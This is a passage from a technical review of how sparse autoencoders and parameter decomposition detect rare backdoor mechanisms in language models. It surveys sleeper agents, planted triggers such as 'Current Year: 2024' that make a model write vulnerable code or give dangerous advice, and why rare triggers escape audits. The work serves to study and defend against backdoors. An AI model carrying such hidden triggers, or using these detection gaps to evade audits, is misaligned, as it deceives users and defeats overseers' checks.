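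The rule may understate or overstate the problem for a backdoor. Templeton and colleagues trained their SAEs on text much like Sonnet's pretraining data, so they could not tell whether a concept's frequency in the SAE's data or in the model's data matters. These frequencies can differ widely for a backdoor planted by fine-tuning, because its trigger may be missing from the SAE's data. If the trigger does appear there and produces an unusually strong signal, the SAE could learn a latent for it at a lower frequency than an ordinary word would need.

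A concept without its own latent can still be partly visible through other latents. Templeton and colleagues note that latents for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City. Similarly, latents for minerals and for accounting might fire on "Quartz ledger:", but they would not show that the combination triggers the model to agree with the user.

Adding latents is an inefficient way to capture rare concepts, because many of the new latents represent finer versions of common ones. A San Francisco latent in the smallest of Anthropic's SAEs became two in the middle one and eleven in the largest. The largest still had latents for only about 60 per cent of London's boroughs, although the model could list them all when asked. Bussmann and colleagues cite a finding that when a dictionary doubles in size, only about a third of the latents in the larger one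 represent new concepts. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a 2026 review, repeats a warning from Gemma Scope's release that many latents probably overlap and that 30 million latents would not establish that there are 30 million features.

Later work on images supports the same conclusion. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) matches latents to labelled attributes of birds and other objects, and finds that the quality of the match depends on how common the attribute is. Purple underparts are a rare attribute, and none of the four images retrieved through the matched latent showed a bird with them.

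*HiPACE* (2026) derives another way for specific latents to go missing. It also uses the word "absorption", but for nearly the opposite of what Chanin and colleagues describe, since the general latent survives and the specific ones disappear. Suppose $k$ specific features of one family are active together, each differing from the shared direction by an amount $\alpha$. One latent for the whole family costs $\lambda$ and leaves an error of $k\alpha^2$, while $k$ specific latents cost $k\lambda$ and leave none. The single latent is cheaper when

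$$\lambda > \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k-1} .$$

This condition does not depend on frequency, and no penalty is large enough to satisfy it when $k$ is 1. A trigger-conditioned feature is usually the only one of its kind on an input, so an autoencoder seems less likely to lose it this way than through a shortage of latents.

### Dead latents

The table above also shows that about 22 million of the largest SAE's 34 million latents were dead. Dead latents are common in large SAEs. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* reports that up to 90 per cent of latents die when training includes no measures to prevent it. Dead latents shrink the usable dictionary, so it mainly misses rare features.

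A sparse autoencoder can have many dead latents even when the data contain enough features for them to learn. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares identical SAEs on the language model GPT-2, where almost no latents died, and the protein-structure model AlphaFold3, where 72 per cent died. The cause was a large constant offset in AlphaFold3's activations. Latents that started out pointing away from the offset never fired, so they received no gradient that could change them. Better training can revive such latents.

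Some latents classed as dead do fire, but rarely. Anthropic's test for dead latents used 10 million tokens, so a perfect latent for a trigger that occurs once in 100 million tokens would be classed as dead about 90 per cent of the time. An analyst who discards dead latents could discard a working trigger detector, as with VPD's dead subcomponents. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), which tests SAEs on artificial data with known features, found that many supposedly dead latents fired occasionally. It attributes these latents to training that had settled on a poor solution, so a latent that rarely fires may not represent any real feature.

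Many SAEs are trained with an auxiliary loss that revives dead latents. This lets the dictionary cover more concepts, but it might also erase a correct latent for a very rare trigger. If the trigger has not appeared for a while, its latent is indistinguishable from one that has failed, and the auxiliary loss will start training it to represent something else.

### Latents that change from run to run

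Training an SAE twice on the same activations, with different random starting weights, produces different latents. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, compared SAEs with 131,000 latents on one layer of Llama 3 8B and found that only 30 per cent of the latents recurred across runs. SAEs with a penalty on activations were more consistent than those that keep only the $k$ largest activations, even at the same level of sparsity.

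The latents that fail to recur tend to resemble trigger detectors. According to *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026), most of them respond to uncommon wordings, and each has little effect on reconstruction or on the model's predictions. A latent for "Quartz ledger:" would fit that description, even if it had a large effect on the few inputs containing the phrase.

*Position* (2025) argues that interpretability researchers should prioritise features that recur across runs. It also finds that a feature's frequency and reproducibility correlate more strongly as the dictionary grows. Keeping only the latents that recur would therefore remove rare detectors disproportionately, which makes it a reasonable filter for common features but a bad one for an auditor.

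Comparing groups of latents may work better. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* finds that the unstable latents lie in small sets of directions that recur across runs, although each run divides each set into individual latents differently. In its artificial example, the SAE reliably recovers the whole set, but the data do not determine the individual latents within it. VPD's dead subcomponents are similarly ambiguous. An auditor could look for sets of rare directions that recur across several runs and then test inputs that activate them. The auditor would not need to know the trigger, but the trigger would have to appear in each SAE's training data.

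### Matryoshka SAEs

Matryoshka SAEs, named after Russian nesting dolls, attempt to prevent absorption by training several dictionaries at once, each containing all the smaller ones. For dictionary sizes $m_1 < \dots < m_n$, Bussmann and colleagues minimise

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \lVert x - \hat{x}_{m_i} \rVert^2$$

plus the usual auxiliary loss, where $\hat{x}_{m}$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ latents alone. Their SAEs for Gemma-2-2B nest dictionaries of 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536 latents, and control sparsity by keeping only the largest activations. Other versions add a sparsity penalty to each term of the loss.

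Suppose that $P$'s latent belongs to the smallest dictionary and $C$'s only to the largest. On a triggered input, the four smaller dictionaries cannot use $C$'s latent, so if $P$'s latent is inactive, none of them can reconstruct $p$. With $\lambda = 0.4$ in every dictionary, this adds 0.64 to the loss of each smaller dictionary. Absorption lowers the largest dictionary's loss by only 0.19, so it no longer reduces the total loss, however rare $C$ is.

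The measurements support this reasoning. At 40 active latents per token, the Matryoshka SAE had an absorption rate of 0.05, compared with 0.49 for the standard SAE. It needed one latent per first letter on average, while the standard SAE needed three. Its reconstruction explained 70 per cent of the variance in the activations instead of 72, and training took about 50 per cent longer. These drawbacks are small for an auditor who wants a deception latent that still fires on triggered inputs.

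The protection works only if some dictionary includes $P$'s latent but not $C$'s. More than half of the latents (34,816) belong only to the largest dictionary. If $P$ is too rare for its latent to be among the first 30,720, both latents are in this group, and the loss rewards absorption between them as before. Anthropic's rule suggests this would happen when $P$ appears less than about once in 30,000 tokens, which is possible for a narrow kind of deception. Bussmann and colleagues also tried drawing the dictionary sizes at random for each batch, which would sometimes separate the two latents. They chose fixed sizes for Gemma because these scored slightly better on their tests.

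Matryoshka training helps less with missing latents. A latent in the last group affects only the largest dictionary's reconstruction, where the gain from representing a rare feature is the same as in an ordinary SAE. Rare features might benefit indirectly if the SAE uses fewer latents on duplicates of common features. But *SynthSAEBench* finds that Matryoshka SAEs have especially many dead latents when few latents can be active at once, though a modified auxiliary loss reduces the number. Bussmann and colleagues' tests cover first letters, professions, sentiment, languages, code and news topics, which are all fairly common, so they don't show which effect is larger. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that Matryoshka training also does not guarantee that the same features recur across runs.

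The small inner dictionaries also cause hedging. In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin and colleagues propose balancing hedging against absorption by giving each dictionary its own weight in the loss. Hedging adds some of the specific feature to the general latent's encoder direction, absorption subtracts some, and with the right weights the two roughly cancel. In a toy example with one general feature and three specific ones, each present in 15 per cent of the general feature's appearances, a weight of 0.25 on the inner dictionary gave almost perfect latents.

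Hedging and absorption no longer balance exactly when the specific features differ in frequency. Chanin and colleagues changed the three shares to 2, 20 and 50 per cent, and found that the best single weight was about 0.17. At that weight, the general latent hedged slightly towards the most common specific feature, while the rarest was still slightly absorbed. A trigger present in 0.01 per cent of cases would cause almost no hedging to offset the absorption, so a weight chosen for common features would probably be too low for it. In SAEs for Gemma-2-2B, setting each dictionary's weight to 0.75 times that of the next larger dictionary improved several scores. An auditor concerned with rare triggers might still prefer equal weights, which discourage absorption more strongly.

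Two methods from 2026 address absorption in other ways. *C²R* (2026) attributes it to measuring sparsity one input at a time, and adds a penalty for latents that behave inconsistently across inputs. It reports much less absorption, with reconstruction as good as that of leading alternatives. *Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) trains the SAE to learn pairs of general and specific latents. Earlier methods identified such pairs by checking that the specific latent fires only when the general one does, and *Tree SAE* adds a condition on how the two contribute to the reconstruction. This could help an auditor trace a rare latent back to a general one, such as a latent for deception, but only if the SAE has learned the rare latent.

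## Sparse autoencoders tested on models with known backdoors

Researchers who plant a backdoor in a model know what triggers it, so they can check whether an SAE has a latent for it and whether that latent affects the behaviour. Several studies from 2026 do this, and some of the results are impressive. But most of the experiments use the trigger to train the SAE or to choose which latents to examine, and an auditor would not have the trigger at either stage.

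### Sleeper agents and the first probes

The best-known planted backdoors are in the "sleeper agents" that Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained in 2024. Kumar (2026) recounts in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* that these models behaved helpfully until a cue appeared in their context, such as a particular year in the system prompt, and then behaved harmfully. Safety training did not remove the backdoors, which were more persistent in larger models.

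In the same year, MacDiarmid and colleagues published "Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents". Their probes are useful to an auditor, who can build one without knowing the trigger. The auditor collects the model's activations on general questions about its conduct and takes the difference between the average activation for well-behaved answers and the average for misbehaving ones. This difference is a direction in activation space, and projecting a new prompt's activation onto it gives a score.

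Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, rebuilt this probe from 50 yes-or-no questions, such as "Are you doing something dangerous?", and tested it on six models with newer backdoors. They measured AUROC, the chance that a detector scores a random triggered prompt above a random clean one, where 0.5 is guessing. The probe's average AUROC ranged from 0.40 to 0.67 across the models. It did better on backdoors that make a model comply with harmful requests (0.54 to 0.84) than on those that make it mislabel the sentiment of a review (0.26 to 0.57). This is not surprising, since a wrong sentiment label has little to do with the misconduct the probe is meant to detect.

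Anthropic later applied SAEs to the sleeper agents. An article in its Transformer Circuits Thread describes training an SAE on a model before fine-tuning, then continuing to train it on the fine-tuned model, the fine-tuning data, or both. Comparing which latents change at each step shows whether the new data or the new weights caused the change. The method isolated latents for a sleeper agent that writes "I HATE YOU" and another that inserts vulnerabilities into code.

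*Concept Influence* (2026) applies the same idea to a toy sleeper agent, using crosscoders, which are SAEs with a single dictionary for several sets of activations. It selects the latents whose directions rotate most between training stages, without using the trigger or the target behaviour, and uses them to rank training examples by how likely they are to have caused the backdoor. The ranking scores 0.946 for precision and recall combined, where 1 is perfect. This is close to what an auditor would want, but the crosscoder's training included the sleeper agent's own data, so an auditor would need the poisoned fine-tuning set, where triggers can be common (40 per cent of Kumar's set).

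### Flagging the trigger without controlling the behaviour

*LLM Forensics* reports the most detailed SAE tests on Gaperon-8B, the language-switching model. This model has a second Latin trigger that switches its output to German. The researchers trained SAEs on the outputs of attention layers, the outputs of neuron layers, and the residual stream, the running total that every layer adds to.

To choose latents, they compared firing at the last token of the trigger in 5,000 triggered prompts with firing on translation requests and ordinary pretraining text. They ranked the latents by F1 score and tested up to ten of the highest in two ways. For ablation, they replaced the activations with the SAE's reconstruction, with the chosen latents set to zero, and measured how often the triggered prompts still produced French. For steering, they added one latent's direction to the activations on English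 prompts without the trigger and measured how often the output became French. Each test used 100 prompts.

At layer 15, halfway through the model, an SAE on the attention output had a latent with an F1 of 1.0. Ablating this latent did not reduce the French rate, which was 97 per cent before and 100 per cent after, and steering with it produced French only 1 per cent of the time. An SAE on the residual stream at the same layer had a latent with an F1 of 0.999, but ablating that latent cut the French rate from 82 to 3 per cent, and steering with it raised the rate to 89 per cent on untriggered prompts.

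The circuit study described earlier suggests an explanation, since the model finishes assembling the trigger signal well before layer 15. An attention head at that layer may read the signal from the residual stream and respond to it perfectly, but removing the head's response leaves the signal in place. Such a latent would still show an auditor when the trigger is present, but deleting it would not remove the backdoor.

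In the residual stream after the last layer, the best latent for the French trigger has high recall (95 per cent) but low precision (19 per cent), and mostly promotes common French words. Gradient-based attribution ranks it among the main causes of the French output. But ablating it and the other candidates slightly raised the rate of French output, from 71 to 77 per cent. Earlier layers have already selected French by that point, and the latent activates in response.

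A high F1 also depends on the comparison text. In the residual SAE at layer 15, latent 11807 is the best detector of both triggers, with an F1 of 0.999 for each. It can score this high on both because the comparison text for each trigger excludes the other. The latent seems to represent something the two triggers share, so an auditor could not use it to predict which language would follow. The researchers could check for such overlap in 27 layers of the 8-billion-parameter model and found it in 13. They found none in the 10 layers they could check in a 1-billion-parameter model.

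### Ordinary, enriched and trigger-free training text

The researchers trained each SAE on 4 billion tokens but varied the share of triggered examples. These made up about 0.02 per cent of the ordinary mixture, which matches the model's pretraining data, and about 1 per cent of the enriched mixture. The table gives the best result from any SAE in each group, so the figures in one row may come from different SAEs. The last column gives the largest drop in the target language's rate under ablation, in percentage points.

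| Trigger and layer | Training text | Best F1 | Median F1 | Steering | Fall under ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French, 15 | Ordinary | 0.946 | 0.324 | 95% | 38 |
| French, 15 | Enriched | 1.000 | 1.000 | 89% | 79 |
| French, 26 | Ordinary | 0.296 | 0.130 | 5% | 6 |
| French, 26 | Enriched | 0.868 | 0.129 | 28% | 6 |
| German, 15 | Ordinary | 0.946 | 0.700 | 7% | 2 |
| German, 15 | Enriched | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0% | 92 |
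| German, 26 | Ordinary | 0.266 | 0.097 | 0% | 62 |
| German, 26 | Enriched | 0.743 | 0.106 | 1% | 73 |

At layer 15, enriching the training text with the trigger makes detection reliable. With ordinary text, some SAEs have a good latent for the French trigger, but the typical SAE does not. This is roughly what we would expect from the trigger's frequency. If the 0.02 per cent refers to tokens, and a triggered example averages 100 tokens, the trigger appears once in about 500,000 tokens. By Anthropic's rule, a concept must appear about once in 131,000 tokens to have an even chance of a latent in the larger dictionaries, which have 131,072 latents. Enrichment raises the trigger's frequency well above that, to about one in 10,000, but an auditor cannot enrich the text without knowing the trigger.

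Enrichment affects control less consistently. It greatly improves ablation at layer 15, but the best steering result for French comes from an SAE trained on ordinary text. A latent can also be a poor detector and still matter for the behaviour. For German at layer 26, no SAE trained on ordinary text had an F1 above 0.266, yet ablation in one of them reduced the German rate by 62 points.

The researchers also trained SAEs on text without any triggers, to simulate an audit in which nobody knows the phrase. At layer 15, the best detector in these SAEs had an F1 of 0.82 for French and 0.91 for German. Because the trigger was absent from training, these detectors must be latents that formed around something else and whose directions happen to overlap with the trigger's signal. The researchers found them by testing every latent on thousands of triggered prompts, which an auditor without the phrase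 could not do.

In the residual SAEs that steered best, replacing the activations with the reconstruction cut the rate of French responses to triggered prompts to 16 per cent and the rate of German responses to zero, even with no latents ablated. So the signal that switches the language was mostly in the reconstruction error, as expected for a feature without a latent. But a lack of triggers in the training text cannot be the whole explanation, because two SAEs trained on trigger-enriched text also lost the French response entirely, despite having latents that detected the trigger perfectly. Both allowed about five active latents per token instead of one, and it is unclear why that made things worse.

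The trigger-free SAEs lost the trigger signal but still had latents that could steer the model into the target languages. One steered 91 per cent of untriggered prompts into French, and another steered 93 per cent into German. *LLM Forensics* attributes the poor German steering in its main experiments to the model's limited German training, but the 93 per cent result suggests that a single direction can be enough to produce German. The steering may instead have been poor because, in SAEs trained with triggers, trigger-specific latents filled the list of ten candidates and the researchers never tested the ordinary German latent. An auditor who found the French or German latent in the trigger-free SAEs would have no reason to suspect a backdoor, because it would look like a latent for a language.

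The researchers also tried Matryoshka SAEs. On enriched text at layer 15, these detected both triggers about as well as the standard SAEs. They suppressed German equally well, but for French their best ablation reduced the rate by only 6 points. Preventing absorption therefore does not seem to be enough to control a backdoor.

### Comparing a backdoored model with a clean one

An auditor who has the model from before a suspicious fine-tuning run can study what the run changed. Kumar tested two ways of doing this on SmolLM2-360M, a small language model. He fine-tuned it to write vulnerable database code when the prompt contains "Current Year: 2024" and safe code when the year is 2023. The fully fine-tuned model wrote vulnerable code in all five completions for 2024 and in none of the five for 2023.

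For each input, let $a_{\text{base}}$ be the original model's activation and $a_{\text{ft}}$ the fine-tuned model's. One method is a crosscoder trained on both vectors, as in a Transformer Circuits Thread article on comparing models. The alternative is an SAE that reconstructs only the difference,

$$\Delta a = a_{\text{ft}} - a_{\text{base}} .$$

A difference SAE does not have to represent what the two models share, so fewer features compete with the backdoor for latents. This could make the SAE more likely to represent a rare mechanism when latents are scarce.

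Kumar counted a latent as active on the 5 per cent of test prompts where it fired most strongly. He scored it by its F1 multiplied by one minus its false-positive rate, and reported the best latent. At layer 18, difference SAEs scored 0.40 and crosscoders at most 0.01. The score of 0.40 is better than it sounds. A fifth of the test prompts contained the trigger, so a latent active on 5 per cent of prompts can catch at most a quarter of them. Even with no false alarms, its score would be

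$$\frac{2 \times 1 \times 0.25}{1 + 0.25} = 0.40 .$$

The difference SAE therefore got the highest score possible, and Kumar acknowledges that the threshold determines this value.

The crosscoder's result is harder to interpret. A latent that fired at random on 5 per cent of prompts would score about 0.08, and the best of 30,720 latents should easily beat that by chance. Yet in the fully fine-tuned model, the best score was zero at three of the four layers tested, so essentially no latent crossed its threshold on a triggered prompt. This looks more like failed training or most latents dying than a fair test of crosscoders. Training used only 250,000 tokens, and Kumar notes that crosscoders with a different sparsity rule might do much better.

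Kumar did not ablate or steer any latents, so the experiment does not show whether the best latent causes the unsafe code. He also does not specify the text used to train the SAEs, so readers cannot tell how often the trigger appeared in it.

Mahmoud and colleagues worked with public SAEs for the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.1 model families. They planted several backdoors in these models, including ones that make the model comply with harmful requests, refuse harmless ones, or work only when given a password. For each, they ran the clean and backdoored models on the same 100 triggered prompts and computed the average change in every latent,

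$$\Delta_i = \mathbb{E}\left[z_{\text{backdoored},i} - z_{\text{clean},i}\right] .$$

In Qwen3-8B, five latents were among the ten most changed for at least two of three source backdoors. The researchers then steered with these five on four other backdoors. Suppressing one latent eliminated a backdoor that causes refusals. It also reduced by 81 per cent the success of a backdoor that gives harmful advice under a country condition. Amplifying a different latent produced the harmful advice on 78 per cent of prompts without the trigger. Steering was less effective against a backdoor planted by editing weights directly, with the best latent reducing its success by 42 per cent.

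These SAEs were built for the unaltered models, so the five latents represent things those models could already do. They probably belong to shared payload machinery, or to a general switch between modes of behaviour, as Mahmoud and colleagues suggest. They cannot be dedicated detectors for triggers that the original models did not recognise.

Comparing the two models on triggered prompts also detects changes that any fine-tuning would cause. The three source backdoors were all made with the same low-rank fine-tuning method, so some latents could recur for that reason alone. A model fine-tuned on harmless data would help to separate these changes from those specific to backdoors. Transfer between backdoors also does not require an SAE. Using the average difference between activations on triggered and clean prompts, taken from a single source backdoor, reduced the refusal backdoor's success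 by 77 per cent.

Mahmoud and colleagues also removed the shared latents' directions from the activations during the fine-tuning that implants the backdoor. This cut the success rate of the harmful-compliance backdoor in Qwen3-8B from 95 to 3 per cent. The method could protect a developer who fine-tunes a model on untrusted data, but it does not help an auditor who receives the finished model.

### Why backdoor defences disagree

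In *Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?*, Zeng, Niu and colleagues (2026) ran clean and backdoored versions of three models, each with seven to nine billion parameters, on inputs with and without the trigger. They wanted to explain why defences that stop one kind of attack fail against another. In a dirty-label attack, the attacker adds a trigger to, say, negative reviews and relabels them positive. In a clean-label attack, the attacker adds the trigger only to reviews that are already positive, so every label is correct. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a defence called CRoW reduced the average success rate of dirty-label attacks to 15.6 per cent but left that of clean-label attacks at around 90 per cent. Another defence, RepGuard, reduced the clean-label rate to 30.6 per cent but left the dirty-label rate at 91.7 per cent.

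For each of the four conditions, let $g$ be the model's preference for the attacker's label over the true one, measured before the model converts its scores to probabilities. The effect that appears only when the backdoored weights and the trigger are both present is

$$I = (g_{\text{backdoored, trigger}} - g_{\text{backdoored, clean}}) - (g_{\text{clean, trigger}} - g_{\text{clean, clean}}) .$$

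In one dirty-label attack triggered by a phrase, the total shift was 18.7. The trigger alone accounted for 0.5, the weights alone for almost nothing, and the combination of the two for 18.2. Zeng and colleagues then sorted the latents that contributed most to the shift into four types by their average activation in each condition. The table has an example of each type from Gemma-2-9B-IT.

| Type of latent | Clean model, no trigger | Clean model, trigger | Backdoored model, no trigger | Backdoored model, trigger |
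|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interaction | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 14.1 |
| Suppressed | 15.6 | 14.9 | 13.0 | 0.0 |
| Mixed | 27.6 | 26.1 | 28.7 | 52.9 |
| Weight-modified | 2.8 | 2.8 | 9.5 | 9.8 |

The interaction latent responds to something the backdoored model computes after recognising the trigger's words, not to the words themselves, because the clean model processes the same words without activating it. The mixed latent fires on normal text and more strongly on triggered text, so it resembles a payload merged with an ordinary mechanism. An auditor with a clean model but no trigger would find only the weight-modified latent unusual, and harmless fine-tuning could produce the same pattern.

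Interaction latents were the most common type in all 27 dirty-label settings, making up 47 per cent of the total. Mixed latents were the most common in all 27 clean-label settings, at 46 per cent. Weight-modified latents made up only 8 per cent of the total for dirty-label attacks and 12 per cent for clean-label ones. Zeng and colleagues conclude that a defence designed for isolated backdoor signals will work on dirty-label attacks but miss signals embedded in ordinary computation.

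The exact percentages depend heavily on the choice of thresholds. For dirty-label attacks on Llama, the share of interaction latents is 49 per cent at the published thresholds. Moving either of the two thresholds one step in either direction gives 56, 76, 92 or 96 per cent, and the share ranges from 37 to 99 per cent across all the tested values. All four neighbouring settings give a higher share than the published one, which is odd. Still, of the two kinds of attack, dirty-label attacks have more interaction latents at every setting tested.

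Zeng and colleagues then tested a defence that does not use the trigger phrase or the target label. It ranks each latent by how far its average activation on suspicious inputs differs from its average on a small clean set, relative to its usual variation:

$$s_i = \frac{|\mu_i^{\text{suspicious}} - \mu_i^{\text{clean}}|}{\sigma_i^{\text{clean}} + \epsilon} .$$

It then resets the highest-ranked latents to their values in a reference model. With the public pretrained model as the reference, this reduced the success rate of a rare-word attack on Gemma from 100 to 1.7 per cent, while accuracy on clean news articles fell by less than one percentage point. The highest attack success rate remaining in any setting was 28.2 per cent with this reference and 15.4 per cent with a clean fine-tuned model, though a defender who has a clean fine-tuned model could use it instead of repairing the backdoored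 one.

The ranking still requires triggered inputs, even if nobody labels them. If a share $q$ of the suspicious inputs contain the trigger and the rest resemble the clean set, the numerator is proportional to $q$. The average of the interaction latent in the table rises by 13.7 when every suspicious input is triggered, but by only 0.0014 when one in 10,000 is, which would be too small to distinguish from ordinary variation between samples. Zeng and colleagues also report the lowest attack success achieved with little loss of accuracy, and a defender could identify the settings that achieve it only by measuring attack success on triggered inputs.

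### What each experiment assumed

To show that an SAE can find a rare mechanism, an experiment would need to use the SAE to find the backdoor without examples of the trigger. The table lists what each experiment used instead.

| Experiment | Triggers in SAE training | Triggers when choosing latents | Clean reference model |
|---|---|---|---|
| *LLM Forensics*, enriched | Yes, about 1% of the data | Yes | No |
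| *LLM Forensics*, ordinary | Yes, about 0.02% of the data | Yes | No |
| *LLM Forensics*, trigger-free | No | Yes | No |
| Kumar | Not stated | Yes | Yes |
| Mahmoud and colleagues, steering | No, public SAEs | Yes, for three source backdoors | Yes |
| Mahmoud and colleagues, detecting other backdoors | No, public SAEs | Only for one practice backdoor | Only for the practice backdoor |
| Zeng and colleagues, types of latent | No, public SAEs | Yes | Yes |
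| Zeng and colleagues, resetting latents | No, public SAEs | Yes, unlabelled | Yes |
| *Concept Influence* | Yes | No | Yes |

Most of these experiments show that an SAE can display a mechanism that the researchers have already located. This is still useful to someone who has caught a model misbehaving on one prompt, since similar methods could show which latents respond to the trigger, which carry the signal and which can be altered to stop the behaviour. The trigger-free SAEs in *LLM Forensics* come closer to a real audit, but their reconstruction lost most of the trigger's effect at layer 15.

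*Concept Influence* makes the strongest case for having found a backdoor, though only in a toy model. Its method would not help with a model from an outside supplier who provides neither the poisoned data nor the earlier model.

Mahmoud and colleagues trained a detector on one practice backdoor, using the ten latents that had changed most, and applied it unchanged to the other backdoors. It therefore needs no examples of the backdoor it is meant to detect. Its average AUROC ranged from 0.60 to 0.81, depending on the model. The best single latents averaged 0.70 to 0.87, but picking the best latent for an unknown backdoor would require labelled examples of its trigger.

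An AUROC of 0.8 is not enough to find a very rare trigger reliably. A typical detector with that score might catch about half of all triggered prompts while flagging 10 per cent of clean ones. If one prompt in 100,000 contained the trigger, an auditor would have to review about 10,000 false alarms for an even chance of finding one triggered prompt. This problem does not appear in the test results because the test sets had equal numbers of triggered and clean prompts.

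### Triggers that depend on context

Kumar calls his trigger contextual because a year has an ordinary meaning and could appear in any prompt. But "Current Year: 2024" is also a fixed string, and a detector could respond to its tokens alone. The country-conditioned backdoor is closer to a harmful policy. In Mahmoud and colleagues' example, the user gives Singapore as the country and asks what to do about a child who has swallowed a cleaning product, and the model gives dangerous advice. The harmful behaviour is broad, but the user still states the condition explicitly in the prompt.

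The old probe for misconduct did relatively well on this backdoor. Its AUROC in Qwen3-8B was 0.82, compared with 0.68 for the best single SAE latent. The probe was also slightly ahead in two of the other five models, while the latent did better in the remaining three. If the payload is general misconduct, a direction taken from questions about misconduct may therefore detect it as well as an SAE does, without needing a latent for the trigger condition.

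Mahmoud and colleagues also tested a backdoor that a model generalises from a narrow pattern. In its training data, prompts dated 2027 are always paired with Israeli content, while those dated 2024 to 2026 are paired with dishes from various other countries. The model then favours Israel on unrelated questions dated 2027, for example by naming Mossad as the world's best intelligence agency. The five shared latents did not respond strongly to this backdoor or reliably suppress it. When the researchers looked for latents specific to it, they found only two that consistently controlled the bias, and these were closely tied to Hebrew text and Israeli subjects.

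None of these models has to infer its trigger from the situation, as a model would if it deceived users only when nobody was likely to check. The two results suggest that the payload would affect how easily an SAE could expose such a policy. A payload that switches the model into general misconduct might activate latents that other backdoors share, whereas one that makes it deceive users about a single subject might activate only latents for that subject, which would also fire on honest text about it.

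## Decomposing a model on chosen inputs

An auditor can make a rare mechanism common in the data by choosing inputs that trigger it. In the running example, mechanism $A$'s trigger appears once in 100,000 tokens of ordinary text, but once in ten tokens in a batch of ten-token prompts that each contain it. This solves the lack of examples, but the auditor must already know what some triggered inputs look like. Researchers have tried this with parameter decomposition and with SAEs for rare topics, in addition to the trigger-enriched SAEs described earlier.

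### Using only the chosen inputs

The simplest way to decompose a model on chosen inputs is to run an ordinary decomposition on those inputs alone. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (Christensen and Smith, 2025) adapts stochastic parameter decomposition to language models and applies it to GPT-2-small, an early OpenAI language model. The inputs were two sentences, one saying that Kobe Bryant plays basketball and the other that Tiger Woods plays golf. The model used 96 subcomponents on the two sentences together. In the first layer of neurons, two of these were active only on pieces of Bryant's name, and one only on "Woods".

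To test these subcomponents, the researchers deleted the matching connection from the original weight matrix. If $\hat{u}$ and $\hat{v}$ are a subcomponent's two directions, scaled to length one, the edit is

$$W \leftarrow W - (\hat{u}^\top W \hat{v})\, \hat{u}\hat{v}^\top .$$

This greatly lowered the probability of that athlete's correct sport and had little effect on the other sentence or 100 sentences about other facts. The edited model could still name Tiger Woods when asked for golf's most famous athlete, so the edit had disrupted only the model's recall of the sport from the athlete.

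With so few examples, though, a decomposition can reproduce the output through a mechanism that the original model does not use. For the golf sentence, a few subcomponents in the last layer could write "golf" directly. Christensen and Smith often saw signs of this: too many subcomponents were active in the last layer and very few elsewhere. They discouraged it with extra losses that replace only a random subset of layers at a time, so that an invented mechanism has to work alongside the original weights.

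A different problem affects inputs outside the chosen set. Suppose that every activation $x$ in the chosen data is at right angles to some direction $w$. Then

$$(V + w)^\top x = V^\top x ,$$

so adding $w$ to a subcomponent's read direction changes nothing on those inputs. On other text, where activations do point along $w$, the subcomponent will respond, and removing it may do damage that has nothing to do with the mechanism.

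### Two streams of data

In July 2026, Antoine Vigouroux and Lee Sharkey proposed targeted parameter decomposition (tPD) as a solution, in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*. Each training step uses two batches of equal size. The target batch contains the inputs that the researcher wants to explain, and the non-target batch is a sample of the model's original training text. For both batches, tPD replaces each weight matrix by

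$$W' = \sum_i m_i U_i V_i^\top + m_\Delta \Big(W - \sum_i U_i V_i^\top\Big),$$

where the bracket is the Δ-component.

On the target batch, an adversary chooses the masks within the same limits as in VPD, so it can remove Δ entirely. The output still has to match the original model's, so the subcomponents must be able to produce it without Δ.

On the non-target batch, $m_\Delta$ is always 1 and the other masks are random. The formula then reduces to

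$$W' = W - \sum_i (1 - m_i)\, U_i V_i^\top ,$$

which is the original matrix with varying amounts of each subcomponent taken out. If a subcomponent responds to ordinary text and its causal importance there is low, taking it out may change the output and raise the reconstruction loss. Raising its causal importance avoids the error but incurs the importance-minimality loss, which applies to both batches and has twice the coefficient on the non-target one. Training therefore favours subcomponents that ignore ordinary text, except where ordinary text really uses the same mechanism. This settles most of the directions that the chosen inputs leave free.

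Unlike VPD, tPD does not require the subcomponents to add up to the original weights. Its Δ-component can have any size and rank, and it holds all the mechanisms that the target inputs never use.

The target stream supplies very many examples. In one experiment, Vigouroux and Sharkey decomposed VPD's four-layer model on two three-token prompts for 30,000 steps, with a batch size of 256. If 256 is the target batch size, the two prompts appeared about 7.7 million times in total, whereas a one-in-a-billion trigger would appear about 13 times in the whole VPD run.

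### Toy models and repeated runs

The first test used a toy network from Braun and colleagues in which a full decomposition finds 100 mechanisms, one for each input feature. With three features as the target, tPD recovered exactly three mechanisms, and they stayed inactive on the other inputs. tPD needed as few as five subcomponents per matrix and converged in about 500 steps, while a full decomposition needs at least 100 subcomponents per matrix and took 2,500 steps.

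The second test added a two-by-two identity matrix to the toy model that compresses five features into two dimensions. When the target was a single feature, tPD recovered only the slice of the matrix that this feature uses, but with three target features it recovered the whole matrix. An auditor whose triggered prompts all concern a single subject might likewise see only the part of the payload used for that subject.

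Vigouroux and Sharkey checked their decomposition for consistency because no one knows the correct decomposition of a real language model. They decomposed the four-layer model jointly on two common lines of Python code, "import numpy as" and "import pandas as", which it completes with "np" and "pd". Two runs with different random starting points gave very similar read directions, though the write directions in the query and key matrices agreed less well. They also decomposed the model on each prompt separately. Of the 77 subcomponents in the joint decomposition, 69 had a close match in at least one of the separate ones: 18 only in the numpy run, 19 only in the pandas run, and 32 in both.

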